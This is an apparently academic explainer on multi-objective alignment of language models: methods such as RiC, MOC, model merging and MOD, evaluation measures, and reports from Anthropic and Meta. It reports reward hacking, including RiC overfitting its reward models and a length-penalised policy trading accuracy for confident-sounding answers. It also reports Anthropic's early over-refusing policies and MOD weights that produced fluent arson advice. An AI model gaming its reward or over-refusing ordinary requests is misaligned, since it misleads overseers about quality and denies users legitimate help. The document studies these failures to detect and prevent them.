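Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues, also puts reward values into the prompt, but the user supplies weights, which the system converts into target scores. The conversion requires knowing the range of each reward. After an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, RiC generates responses for randomly chosen preferences and fine-tunes the model on the best ones.

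Lee and colleagues rescored responses from several methods with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. RiC's results collapsed, even though it had trained well under the original reward models. It had probably learned what those particular models score highly rather than the qualities they were supposed to measure.

MOC, the method in *One Model for All*, puts the weights themselves into the prompt and trains with PPO. As well as maximising the weighted reward, He and colleagues penalise the policy when its average reward vector is too far from the preference vector $\mathbf{p}$:

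$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}],\, \mathbf{p}) - \phi\big)$$

Here MSE is the mean squared difference and $\phi$ is the tolerance. The penalty should make the weights' effect more predictable, but it can favor a worse policy. For a preference of $(0.8, 0.2)$, a policy with average rewards of $(0.9, 0.9)$ has an MSE of 0.25, while a policy that averages exactly $(0.8, 0.2)$ has an MSE of 0, although it is worse on both objectives. He and colleagues accept this, arguing that a higher reward isn't always a better outcome when the aim is control. The penalty also makes the result depend on how the team scales its rewards.

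MOC balances the two aims using advantages that PPO has already computed, which avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. This let He and colleagues fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 graphics card. They tested it on helpfulness paired with either harmlessness or humour. The rewards followed the order of the weights, with a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with an average of 0.85 for RiC.

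MOC also handled weights that weren't used in training, but each new weight lay between two that were used, because training covered both extremes and every step of 0.1 between them. Reward models produced all the scores, and neither pair of objectives included truthfulness or verbosity.

### Merging models trained on single objectives

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and averages their parameters:

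$$\theta(w) = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

For a user who wants 70% helpfulness and 30% concision, the provider merges two models by setting each parameter to 0.7 times its value in the helpfulness model plus 0.3 times its value in the concision model. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. But the provider has to store every single-objective model and build a new merged model for each balance, so merging suits a few presets better than thousands of individual settings.

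Averaging parameters works when the fine-tuning changes are small enough to have a roughly linear effect. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting model, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ the change made by training on objective $i$, and $f$ the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Then

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i \tau_i\Big) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_i w_i\, J(x)\,\tau_i$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the parameters. With weights that add up to 1, the right-hand side is the weighted average of the separate models' scores.

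*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which averaging models' parameters fails. An attention layer multiplies two matrices, so flipping the sign of both leaves its behaviour unchanged. Two models that differ only in this way give identical answers, but averaging them equally turns both matrices into zeros. Models that start from the same parameters and receive modest fine-tuning are unlikely to differ this much. Shi and colleagues also prove that, with the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a given set of preference weights isn't always among the merged models.

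Extrapolating beyond the trained models is riskier than interpolating between them. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train one update for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then added different multiples of each to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When he multiplied the verbosity update by factors of up to five, ordinary merging became unstable, and helpfulness collapsed at some settings.

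Erdogan's remedy is to make the linear approximation exact during training by defining the model's output as the right-hand side of the equation above, so the updates add. The results then changed smoothly, usually with higher helpfulness at the same or lower verbosity. Training took about 3.5 hours per objective instead of 2.5. The results are promising, but the comparison of generated answers used only 100 prompts and the same reward model as DPA.

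### Multiplying next-token probabilities

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), Shi and colleagues' method, also starts with one model per objective, but it leaves their parameters alone and combines their predictions. The rule follows from the exact solution in the first section. If each model $\pi_i$ is the best policy for its own reward $r_i$, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, then

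$$ e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta} = Z_i(x)\,\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The best policy for the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}$. Substituting for each exponential gives

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i} = \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

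The $Z_i(x)$ disappear because they are the same for every response, and the reference model cancels because the weights add up to 1. In principle, the trained models are therefore enough to find the best policy for any weights, without reward models or further training.

This rule applies to whole responses, but MOD uses it one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest product. Suppose a model has just written the date of the canal's opening and can either stop or add some history. The helpfulness model gives stopping a probability of 0.1 and continuing 0.9, while the concision model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.28$ for stopping and $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.42$ for continuing, so the answer continues. It would stop if the weight on helpfulness were below about 0.39.

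Choosing token by token is only an approximation, because a token that scores well now can lead to continuations that score poorly under one of the models. Trained models also aren't exactly optimal for their rewards, but Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is small if the models are close to optimal.

With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD achieved an overall reward 12.8% higher than merging parameters did. MOD was worse than separately trained policies at balancing harmlessness with humour, but generally better than them on summaries.

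MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they share a vocabulary. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. But with roughly equal weights it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models alone.

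Some weights produce dangerous answers. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a harmlessness model a weight of −4, then asked about setting fire to a house. The merged model repeated a single word, but MOD gave fluent, encouraging advice. A provider that lets users set weights therefore has to limit their range, especially for objectives that protect other people.

### Which preferences to train on, and what each route costs

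The developer of a single model that reads preference weights from the prompt has to decide which weights to train it on. Lee and colleagues show that no fixed choice works for every combination of preferences. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs. Sampling more extreme weights widened the range again.

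MAESTRO, a method that appeared in October 2026, changes the mix of weights during training. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which ensures that they add up to 1. The distribution's parameters control whether the draws cluster in the middle or near the extremes. Before each PPO update, MAESTRO generates eight responses with different weights and ranks them on every objective. It then shifts the distribution towards weights whose responses rank poorly on the objectives those weights favour, so the policy trains more on the preferences it follows poorly. The rankings are noisy, however, because the eight responses answer different prompts and some prompts are easier than others.

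On both pairs of objectives, MAESTRO matched or beat the three fixed distributions that Lee and colleagues tried. It also needed the least compute to train. The GPU hours in the table are for Llama 2 7B with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. The study didn't include MOD, but MOD can use the same single-objective models that merging uses.

| Route | Training, GPU hours | Serving | Control |
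|---|---|---|---|
| A policy for each balance | 102 for 11 balances | one model per balance, all stored | trained for each setting, with nothing in between |
| Preference in the prompt | 9 (MAESTRO), 20 (RiC) | one model | continuous, but depends on the model following the numbers |
| Merged parameters | 19 | one merged model per balance | continuous, but nobody trained the model at intermediate settings |
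| MOD | about the same as merging | every model runs for every token | derived from the optimum, but approximate in practice |

Putting the preference in the prompt is the best default for a service with many users, since one model can handle requests with different weights at the same time. Merging and MOD are more useful to a team that already has the single-objective models and wants to try out weights before committing to a training run. MOD uses less memory with one shared base model and a small add-on for each objective, but each token still takes several predictions. The evidence that MAESTRO needs little compute comes from one study by its developers, which used reward models as judges and had no verbosity objective.

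### Preferences outside the training range

DPA's training did not cover directions beyond $(0.71, -0.71)$, so a user who wants even shorter answers, for example with $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, -0.87)$, may get poor ones. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix that needs no retraining. The system generates responses for several nearby directions, some closer to the trained range. A reward model then scores all the responses using the direction the user asked for, and the system returns the best one.

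To make the comparison fair, Mao and colleagues gave the ordinary method as many attempts as their own, generating the same number of responses from the user's own direction and picking the best. In the best case, their method won 69% of comparisons on preferences that training had covered poorly. They also prove that the method is better on average, but the proof assumes that nearby directions produce better responses by the user's own standard, which is most of what they need to prove.

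Each answer now requires generating several responses and scoring each one with a reward model. That is reasonable for an occasional unusual request, but if many users want very short answers, it makes more sense to retrain on a wider range of directions.

### Inferring the weights from the prompt

The user may not need to give any weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to predict them from the prompt. They take the response that raters preferred, score it on every objective, and turn the scores into target weights:

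$$w_k^* = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The idea is that a preferred response must have struck a good balance for its prompt.

But the quality a winning response scores highest on may not be the reason it won. Suppose a rater who wants only the date prefers the one-sentence Suez answer B to the longer answer C. Both are fully truthful and C is more helpful, but B wins because it is more concise. B's scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and concision are (3, 4, 3), so with $\tau = 1$ the formula assigns 58% of the weight to truthfulness and 21% to concision. Learning from the differences between the two responses, as ArmoRM's gating network does, would identify concision as the deciding quality.

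Even so, predicted weights worked better than equal ones when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback's four qualities. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rate against a GPT-4 model was 44.2% with equal weights and 63.5% with predicted ones. Some of that gain comes from a weak baseline, since equal weights scored below both the supervised model (48.5%) and PPO with a single reward (55.3%). On AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length, predicted weights raised the win rate from 44.8% to 50.4%, and there equal weights were the strongest of the rival methods.

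### Numbers or "be brief"

Liu and colleagues argue that users struggle to choose weights, though they didn't test this with users. The claim is plausible, because the study of stated priorities in the section on labels found that some people rate all their priorities equally. A weight of 0.6 also has no obvious meaning, because its effect depends on the reward scales, which users never see, and on what the prompt allows.

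"Be brief" is much easier to say, and the user can see at a glance whether the model complied. But instructions don't always work as well as training. When Lee and colleagues gave the base model the same percentages as their trained policy, its responses barely changed, and the trained policy covered a range of rewards four to five times as wide. This is evidence against giving percentages to a model that hasn't learned to use them, but the experiment didn't test plain requests, and the base model dates from 2023.

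A request such as "Be brief" indicates what length the model should aim for, but not whether it should drop a qualification that makes the answer true. Numerical weights specify this, which makes them useful to developers. He and colleagues suggest a small module that translates ordinary requests into weights. When a user asks for a short answer, the module could set a verbosity target and leave the truthfulness minimum unchanged, since few people who ask for a short answer mean that it may be wrong.

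A system can also learn the setting from the user's choices between responses, so the user doesn't have to think about numbers. Someone who picks the shorter response in the DPA example shows that they mind an extra point of verbosity more than losing a quarter of a point of helpfulness. The two responses should be equally accurate, or the system may treat the user's failure to notice an error as a preference.

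## Testing whether the balance has improved

After multi-objective training, a team has several scores to compare, and often several policies or settings. To judge the result, the team needs scores that the training hasn't distorted and a way to compare whole sets of trade-offs.

### Reading a front plot

A front plot has one axis for each objective, and each point gives the average scores of one policy, or of one adjustable policy at one setting. Suppose a method's points for helpfulness and concision are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). If, for each of these, a second method has a point that dominates it, no user has a reason to prefer the first method. If the two fronts cross, each method suits some users better. If a method's points bunch together, users have little choice between trade-offs, even if the points are good.

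*Hypervolume* turns a front into one number. It is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than everything on the plot, or the volume if there are three objectives. With a reference of (0, 0), the best available concision is 3 for helpfulness between 0 and 1, 2 for helpfulness between 1 and 2, and 1 between 2 and 3. The area is therefore

$$1 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 6$$

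The choice of reference point can decide which method wins. A single policy at (2.5, 2.5) covers 6.25, slightly more than the three-point front. If we move the reference to (−1, −1), the front covers 13 and the single policy 12.25, because extreme points count for more when the reference is lower. Lee and colleagues set their reference just below the lowest score any compared method received on each objective, so adding one very poor method could change the order of the others.

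Hypervolumes from different reward models aren't comparable because they depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying one objective's scores by ten multiplies every area by ten, though the methods stay in the same order if the reference point is rescaled too. A nonlinear change of scale, such as converting a reward model's raw scores to probabilities, can change the order. If we take the square root of every coordinate and keep the reference at (0, 0), the front covers an area of 2.64 and the single policy covers 2.5, so the order reverses again.

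Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which setting produced which point. Here are three invented policies that a user can adjust, each tested with all the weight on concision, then equal weights, then all the weight on helpfulness. The weighted score multiplies each average score by the weight the user asked for.

| Policy | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst weighted score | Gap between best and worst |
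|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights: (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | 6 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |
| Does the opposite: (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) | 6 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the weights: always (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first two policies have the same hypervolume, although the second gives users the reverse of what they asked for. The average weighted score distinguishes them, and the worst weighted score measures how well a policy serves the user it serves worst. The gap is smallest for the policy that ignores its instructions, so a small gap is a good sign only if the other scores are good too.

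Lee and colleagues report all four measures, averaged over five training runs. On their summarisation task, the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the source. The methods they evaluate include Bone Soups, which merges models that were each trained on a mixture of rewards, and Panacea, which builds the user's weights into the network's parameters.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst weighted score | Gap |
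|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| RiC | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

A different method leads in each column. MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume is only 0.008, and its standard deviation across runs is 0.111, so it is effectively tied with Bone Soups. On the two assistant tasks in the same comparison, MAESTRO led on all four measures, which is much stronger evidence. When a paper reports only hypervolume, the improvement may be real, or the measure may have been chosen because it favours the method.

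### Scores from outside the training loop

These measures help only if the scores are accurate. A rise in the reward used for training is weak evidence of improvement, because training pushes the model toward responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance. Among responses that score 2 points above average, 1 point is quality and 1 point is error, on average. A second reward model with unrelated errors would score these responses 1 point above average, which matches their true quality. But if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because both overrate long answers, the second model would score them 1.6 points above average. A held-out reward model is therefore most useful when its training data and base model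 differ from those of the first. This check can catch failures like RiC's collapse under unfamiliar reward models, described in the previous section.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Wang and others of a recent Skywork reward model. The audit tested 17 features in rewrites of the same length. The reward model favoured 10 that a strong language-model judge counted against a response, including triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official, and invented supporting details. A policy that learned to add invented details would look more helpful by this reward model's scores while becoming less truthful.

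Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem if the judge applies the same rubric as the reward. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mahmoud and others in which a weak model graded responses against a rubric during GRPO. As training went on, the weak model gave credit for more criteria, but stronger judges rejected a growing share of this new credit, from 39% up to 65%.

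Human comparisons are better evidence, but raters in several of the earlier examples preferred longer answers or missed errors. Small samples are also noisy. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

Task measures, such as the share of questions answered correctly or the number of tokens used, don't depend on anyone's taste. Each covers only a narrow part of what users want, so they work best alongside human comparisons.

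### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's language-model judge compares each answer with a baseline model's, and in the original version a policy could raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression for each model that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form,

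$$P(\text{model } m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\big(q_m + a_m\,\Delta_m(x) + d_m(x)\big)$$

Here $q_m$ is the model's quality, $\Delta_m(x)$ measures how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $a_m$ is the effect of length, and $d_m(x)$ allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta_m(x)$ set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

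Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons with the baseline on similar prompts, which corresponds to a value of 0.41 inside the brackets. If length contributes 0.6 to that value, the remainder is −0.19. The length-controlled win rate is then 45%, so the policy's apparent advantage came entirely from writing longer responses.

To check the correction, the developers compared AlpacaEval's ranking of models with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, agreement rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though *RainbowPO* gives the starting figure as 0.93. The agreement is high partly because the models on a leaderboard differ widely in quality, so it doesn't show that the test can distinguish two versions of the same policy.

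Researchers were still using length-controlled win rates in 2026, and they are a sensible check on whether a policy is winning through length alone, but they control for length only partially. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yuan and others in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the instructed answer length changed. Like the length corrections described earlier, the regression also can't separate padding from useful detail. And a single win rate doesn't show whether truthfulness improved along with helpfulness.

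### Counting correct, wrong and abstained answers

Measuring truthfulness requires three numbers, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. This invented example has 100 questions. The last two columns use the earlier scoring rule, in which a correct answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts $\lambda$.

| Policy | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when it answered | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
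|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 40 | 56% | 10 | −70 |
| After, version 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 71% | 30 | −10 |
| After, version 2 | 30 | 65 | 5 | 86% | 25 | 15 |

Version 1 halves the errors without losing any correct answers, but its accuracy is the same as before training. The share correct among attempted questions favours version 2, even though that version answers only about a third of all questions. Readers who have the counts of correct answers, errors and unanswered questions can apply whatever penalty suits their use.

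SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, grades answers in these three categories. Kalai and colleagues used it for their 2026 experiment on stated penalties. The CRAG benchmark, which TruthRL's developers used, suits policies that look things up. TriviaQA dates from 2017 and is probably too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, though it still works for small ones. Public questions can leak into training data, so a team should also write some new ones.

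Short questions don't test long answers, so for long answers a team should count both the true and the false claims in each one, not just the share that are true. If the policy's answers indicate confidence, the team can also check whether the confident ones are right more often.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why all these measures belong in the same test. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with the Skywork model from the audit supplying the reward $R$ and a charge for length:

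$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

This $\lambda$ is the length penalty, which they set to 0, 4 or 8. At 8, every 100 tokens reduced the reward by 8 points. At each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds for 600 steps each, and capped responses at 256 tokens during training.

Each policy then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, it also gave a probability that each answer was correct.

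| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | 95% interval at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 | 161–179 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60–0.63 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.29–0.52 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.32–0.50 |
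| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Correct answers dropped when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54–0.66 |

To calculate the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones. The last row is from a sycophancy test, in which a user questions the model's answer.

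The strongest penalty lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points and made stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty had almost no effect on either, so the penalty was responsible. A team that checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have called the penalty a success, because answers became 17% shorter and MMLU accuracy did not change. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

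Lamparth and colleagues explain this as one bias replacing another, which they call *reward bias substitution*. Earlier studies found that reward models favour confident answers and give correct answers lower scores when they hedge. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the policy can recover some of its lost reward by sounding confident.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase coming from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the policy came to rely more on confidence to earn its reward.

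They also didn't count abstentions or refusals, though they argue that a rise is unlikely. Their averages weakly suggest that some answers were unusable. On any one set of answers, the calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, yet at $\lambda = 8$ the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43. One possible reason is that about one answer in twenty had no usable confidence and counted only as wrong. That would explain just 2 of the 15 points, but a separate count of such answers would have shown whether it happened.

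The accuracy interval at $\lambda = 8$ is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at $\lambda = 4$ are not clearly distinguishable from noise. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage, but it used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so the result may not be typical.

In a separate test, eight models replied to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Across 14,375 replies, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore also encourage models to agree with users, although it didn't in the GRPO experiment.

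### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Lamparth and colleagues go further, arguing that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench use fixed responses, but what a policy learns also depends on which qualities occur together in the responses its starting model tends to write.

Their proof uses a simplified example. Suppose each response has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, and the reward model simply adds the three. A correction then removes length from the sum. Suppose also that the three follow a normal distribution across the starting model's responses, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In the exact solution, training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward gives the three features weights $\mathbf{c}$, this shifts their averages by $\Sigma\mathbf{c}/\beta$.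 The correction changes $\mathbf{c}$ from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$, so the average of feature $j$ changes by

$$-\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{feature } j)}{\beta}$$

Lu and Jiang derived the same dependence on covariance for small training steps. The table shows this dependence for four invented starting models with $\beta = 1$.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
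|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but the bias has partly moved |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias displaced |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed test set can be identical in all four rows, and then every score on the test set is identical too, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in it. To tell the rows apart, a team has to train policies with and without the correction and measure confidence and quality in their responses. Lamparth and colleagues' second theorem is that these measurements are sufficient, which is close to true by definition because they define the four outcomes by the changes in confidence and quality.

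The proof shows that misleading cases exist, not that they are common. Fixed tests have some predictive value. Wen and others trained ten reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.61 between RewardBench accuracy and the performance of the resulting PPO policies. The proof also requires that the test responses not come from the starting policy. If they do, a team can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the outcome without training, although the estimate is poor when the trained policy writes things that the starting policy rarely wrote.

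Someone also has to list the features to track and decide which are irrelevant to quality. A test that covers length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a shift to heavy formatting. Tracking averages misses changes that cancel out, such as some answers becoming too sure and others too timid. The definition of displacement is odd because it counts any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease. A length penalty that also reduced flattery would count as having partly displaced the bias, though most people would welcome less flattery.

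### What 30 earlier papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training and concluded that none had shown that its correction removed a bias rather than displacing it. In five, the policy's results got worse in at least one setting. Twelve reported better results from trained policies or from responses selected with the corrected reward, but didn't track other features the correction might have changed. These twelve include Shen and colleagues' paired reward models, ODIN and Bias Fitting. The remaining thirteen, including ArmoRM and HelpSteer, didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's results. No paper measured how confident the resulting policies had become.

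The count of five failures uses a harsh standard, since one bad setting is enough for a method to be included. The method by Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey, improved results with four of five reward models. Most of the results are win rates from language-model judges, which may themselves prefer longer responses. Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO counts as a failure because its summarisation win rate fell from about 56% to 45% at one value of $\beta$. Park and colleagues called their changes statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is significant.

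The survey also gives a reason for independent tests. Two later teams re-implemented ODIN and found no advantage over an uncorrected policy, although one team's training run may have failed.

The main complaint is valid, and it applies to multi-objective training in general. A team that gives concision a new weight has changed the reward, so it should check truthfulness again, even if nobody changed the truthfulness reward.

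### A test procedure

1. Before training, write down the weights or minimums that define an improvement, and set aside prompts that neither the policy nor the reward models will train on. Include questions with known answers, requests that need one line and requests that need a page.
2. Train a control policy that differs only in the change under test, such as a length penalty of zero. Use at least three or four random seeds for each version.
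3. Generate answers from the starting model, the control and the new policy. Score them with reward models that played no part in training, and plot the fronts with the variation between seeds.
4. Count correct, wrong and abstained answers, and compare each answer's length with what its prompt called for.
5. Track stated confidence, agreement with the user and formatting, even if no reward mentions them.
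6. Have people compare a sample of answers, with one question for each objective and with sources for checking claims.
7. Before claiming that a method works in general, repeat the test from a second starting model of a different family.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The policy exploits the reward model | The training reward rises while held-out scores and human judgements stay flat or fall |
| Length passes for quality | The win rate rises along with length, and the gain disappears in the length-controlled rate |
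| The policy abstains too much | Errors fall, but correct answers fall too and abstentions rise |
| The policy guesses | Abstentions fall, and most of the new answers are wrong |
| The length correction is too strong | Answers to requests for detail become too short and lose correct content |
| The average hides bad lengths | Average length is on target, but many individual answers are far too long or too short |
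| One bias replaces another | The targeted bias shrinks, while confidence, agreement or formatting moves away from the control's level |
| One objective pays for another | The combined score keeps rising after one objective has passed its peak |
| The policy ignores the user's weights | The points for different weights bunch together or come in the wrong order |

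## What model developers have reported

Most of the experiments so far used small models and objectives that researchers chose for the purpose. Companies that release assistants to millions of users face the same trade-offs, and some have described how they handled them.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons in 2022 for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

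Anthropic then trained a single reward model on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data. To measure how far the two objectives conflicted, it also trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind, probably because the response labeled better usually complies with the request in the helpfulness data but often refuses it in the harmlessness data.

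Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both standards, and larger models were less sensitive to the balance between them. When Anthropic raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Anthropic suggests that the reward model may identify the kind of prompt and then score the response accordingly. ArmoRM's gating network explicitly does something similar.

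More seriously, many of the policies from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Anthropic concluded that it had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A policy can get a very good harmlessness score by recognising harmful requests and answering "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. The maths models in the GDPO experiments likewise learned to stop early before they learned to solve harder problems.

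The labels made this worse because crowdworkers picked the more harmful response and the conversation continued from there. The policy could learn from the data what to avoid, but saw few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. Anthropic partly fixed the imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

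Anthropic didn't collect a separate dataset for honesty. The instructions told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", and the larger models improved on TruthfulQA after RLHF. Anthropic still didn't expect human feedback to be the best way to train honesty, because raters don't penalise errors they fail to notice. In one example, a model explained the origin of the word "gaol" with small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to find.

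In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human feedback only for helpfulness. It first trained a purely helpful assistant, then used AI feedback to train it to be harmless.

### Llama 2's rule for choosing a reward

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model would have to both pick the better response and distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. Separate datasets also let Meta give annotators specific instructions for each quality.

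The two reward models were less specialised than one would expect from their names. The table shows how often each one gave the higher score to the response that annotators preferred.

| Reward model | Safety pairs, all | Safety pairs, clearest preferences | Helpfulness pairs, all | Helpfulness pairs, clearest preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

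Meta's helpfulness model did almost as well on safety pairs as its safety model, whereas Anthropic's helpfulness-only models did worse than chance on harmlessness. Meta's model probably did better because Meta trained it partly on safety comparisons. Meta also made helpfulness comparisons 10% of the safety model's data, which especially improved accuracy when both responses were safe. These results support using separate outputs, but they don't show that each output should learn only from its own labels.

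During PPO, Meta used one of the two scores for each response instead of adding them. With $R_s$ as the safety score and $R_h$ as the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the rule was

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. It then converted the chosen score with the logit function, $\log\frac{R_c}{1-R_c}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1, and standardised the result to balance it properly with the KL penalty.

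On a tagged prompt, helpfulness counts for nothing. On any other prompt, safety counts only if its score falls below 0.15. Here are three invented responses to an untagged prompt:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used | After the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Helpful, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +2.2 |
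| Safe but unhelpful | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.2 |

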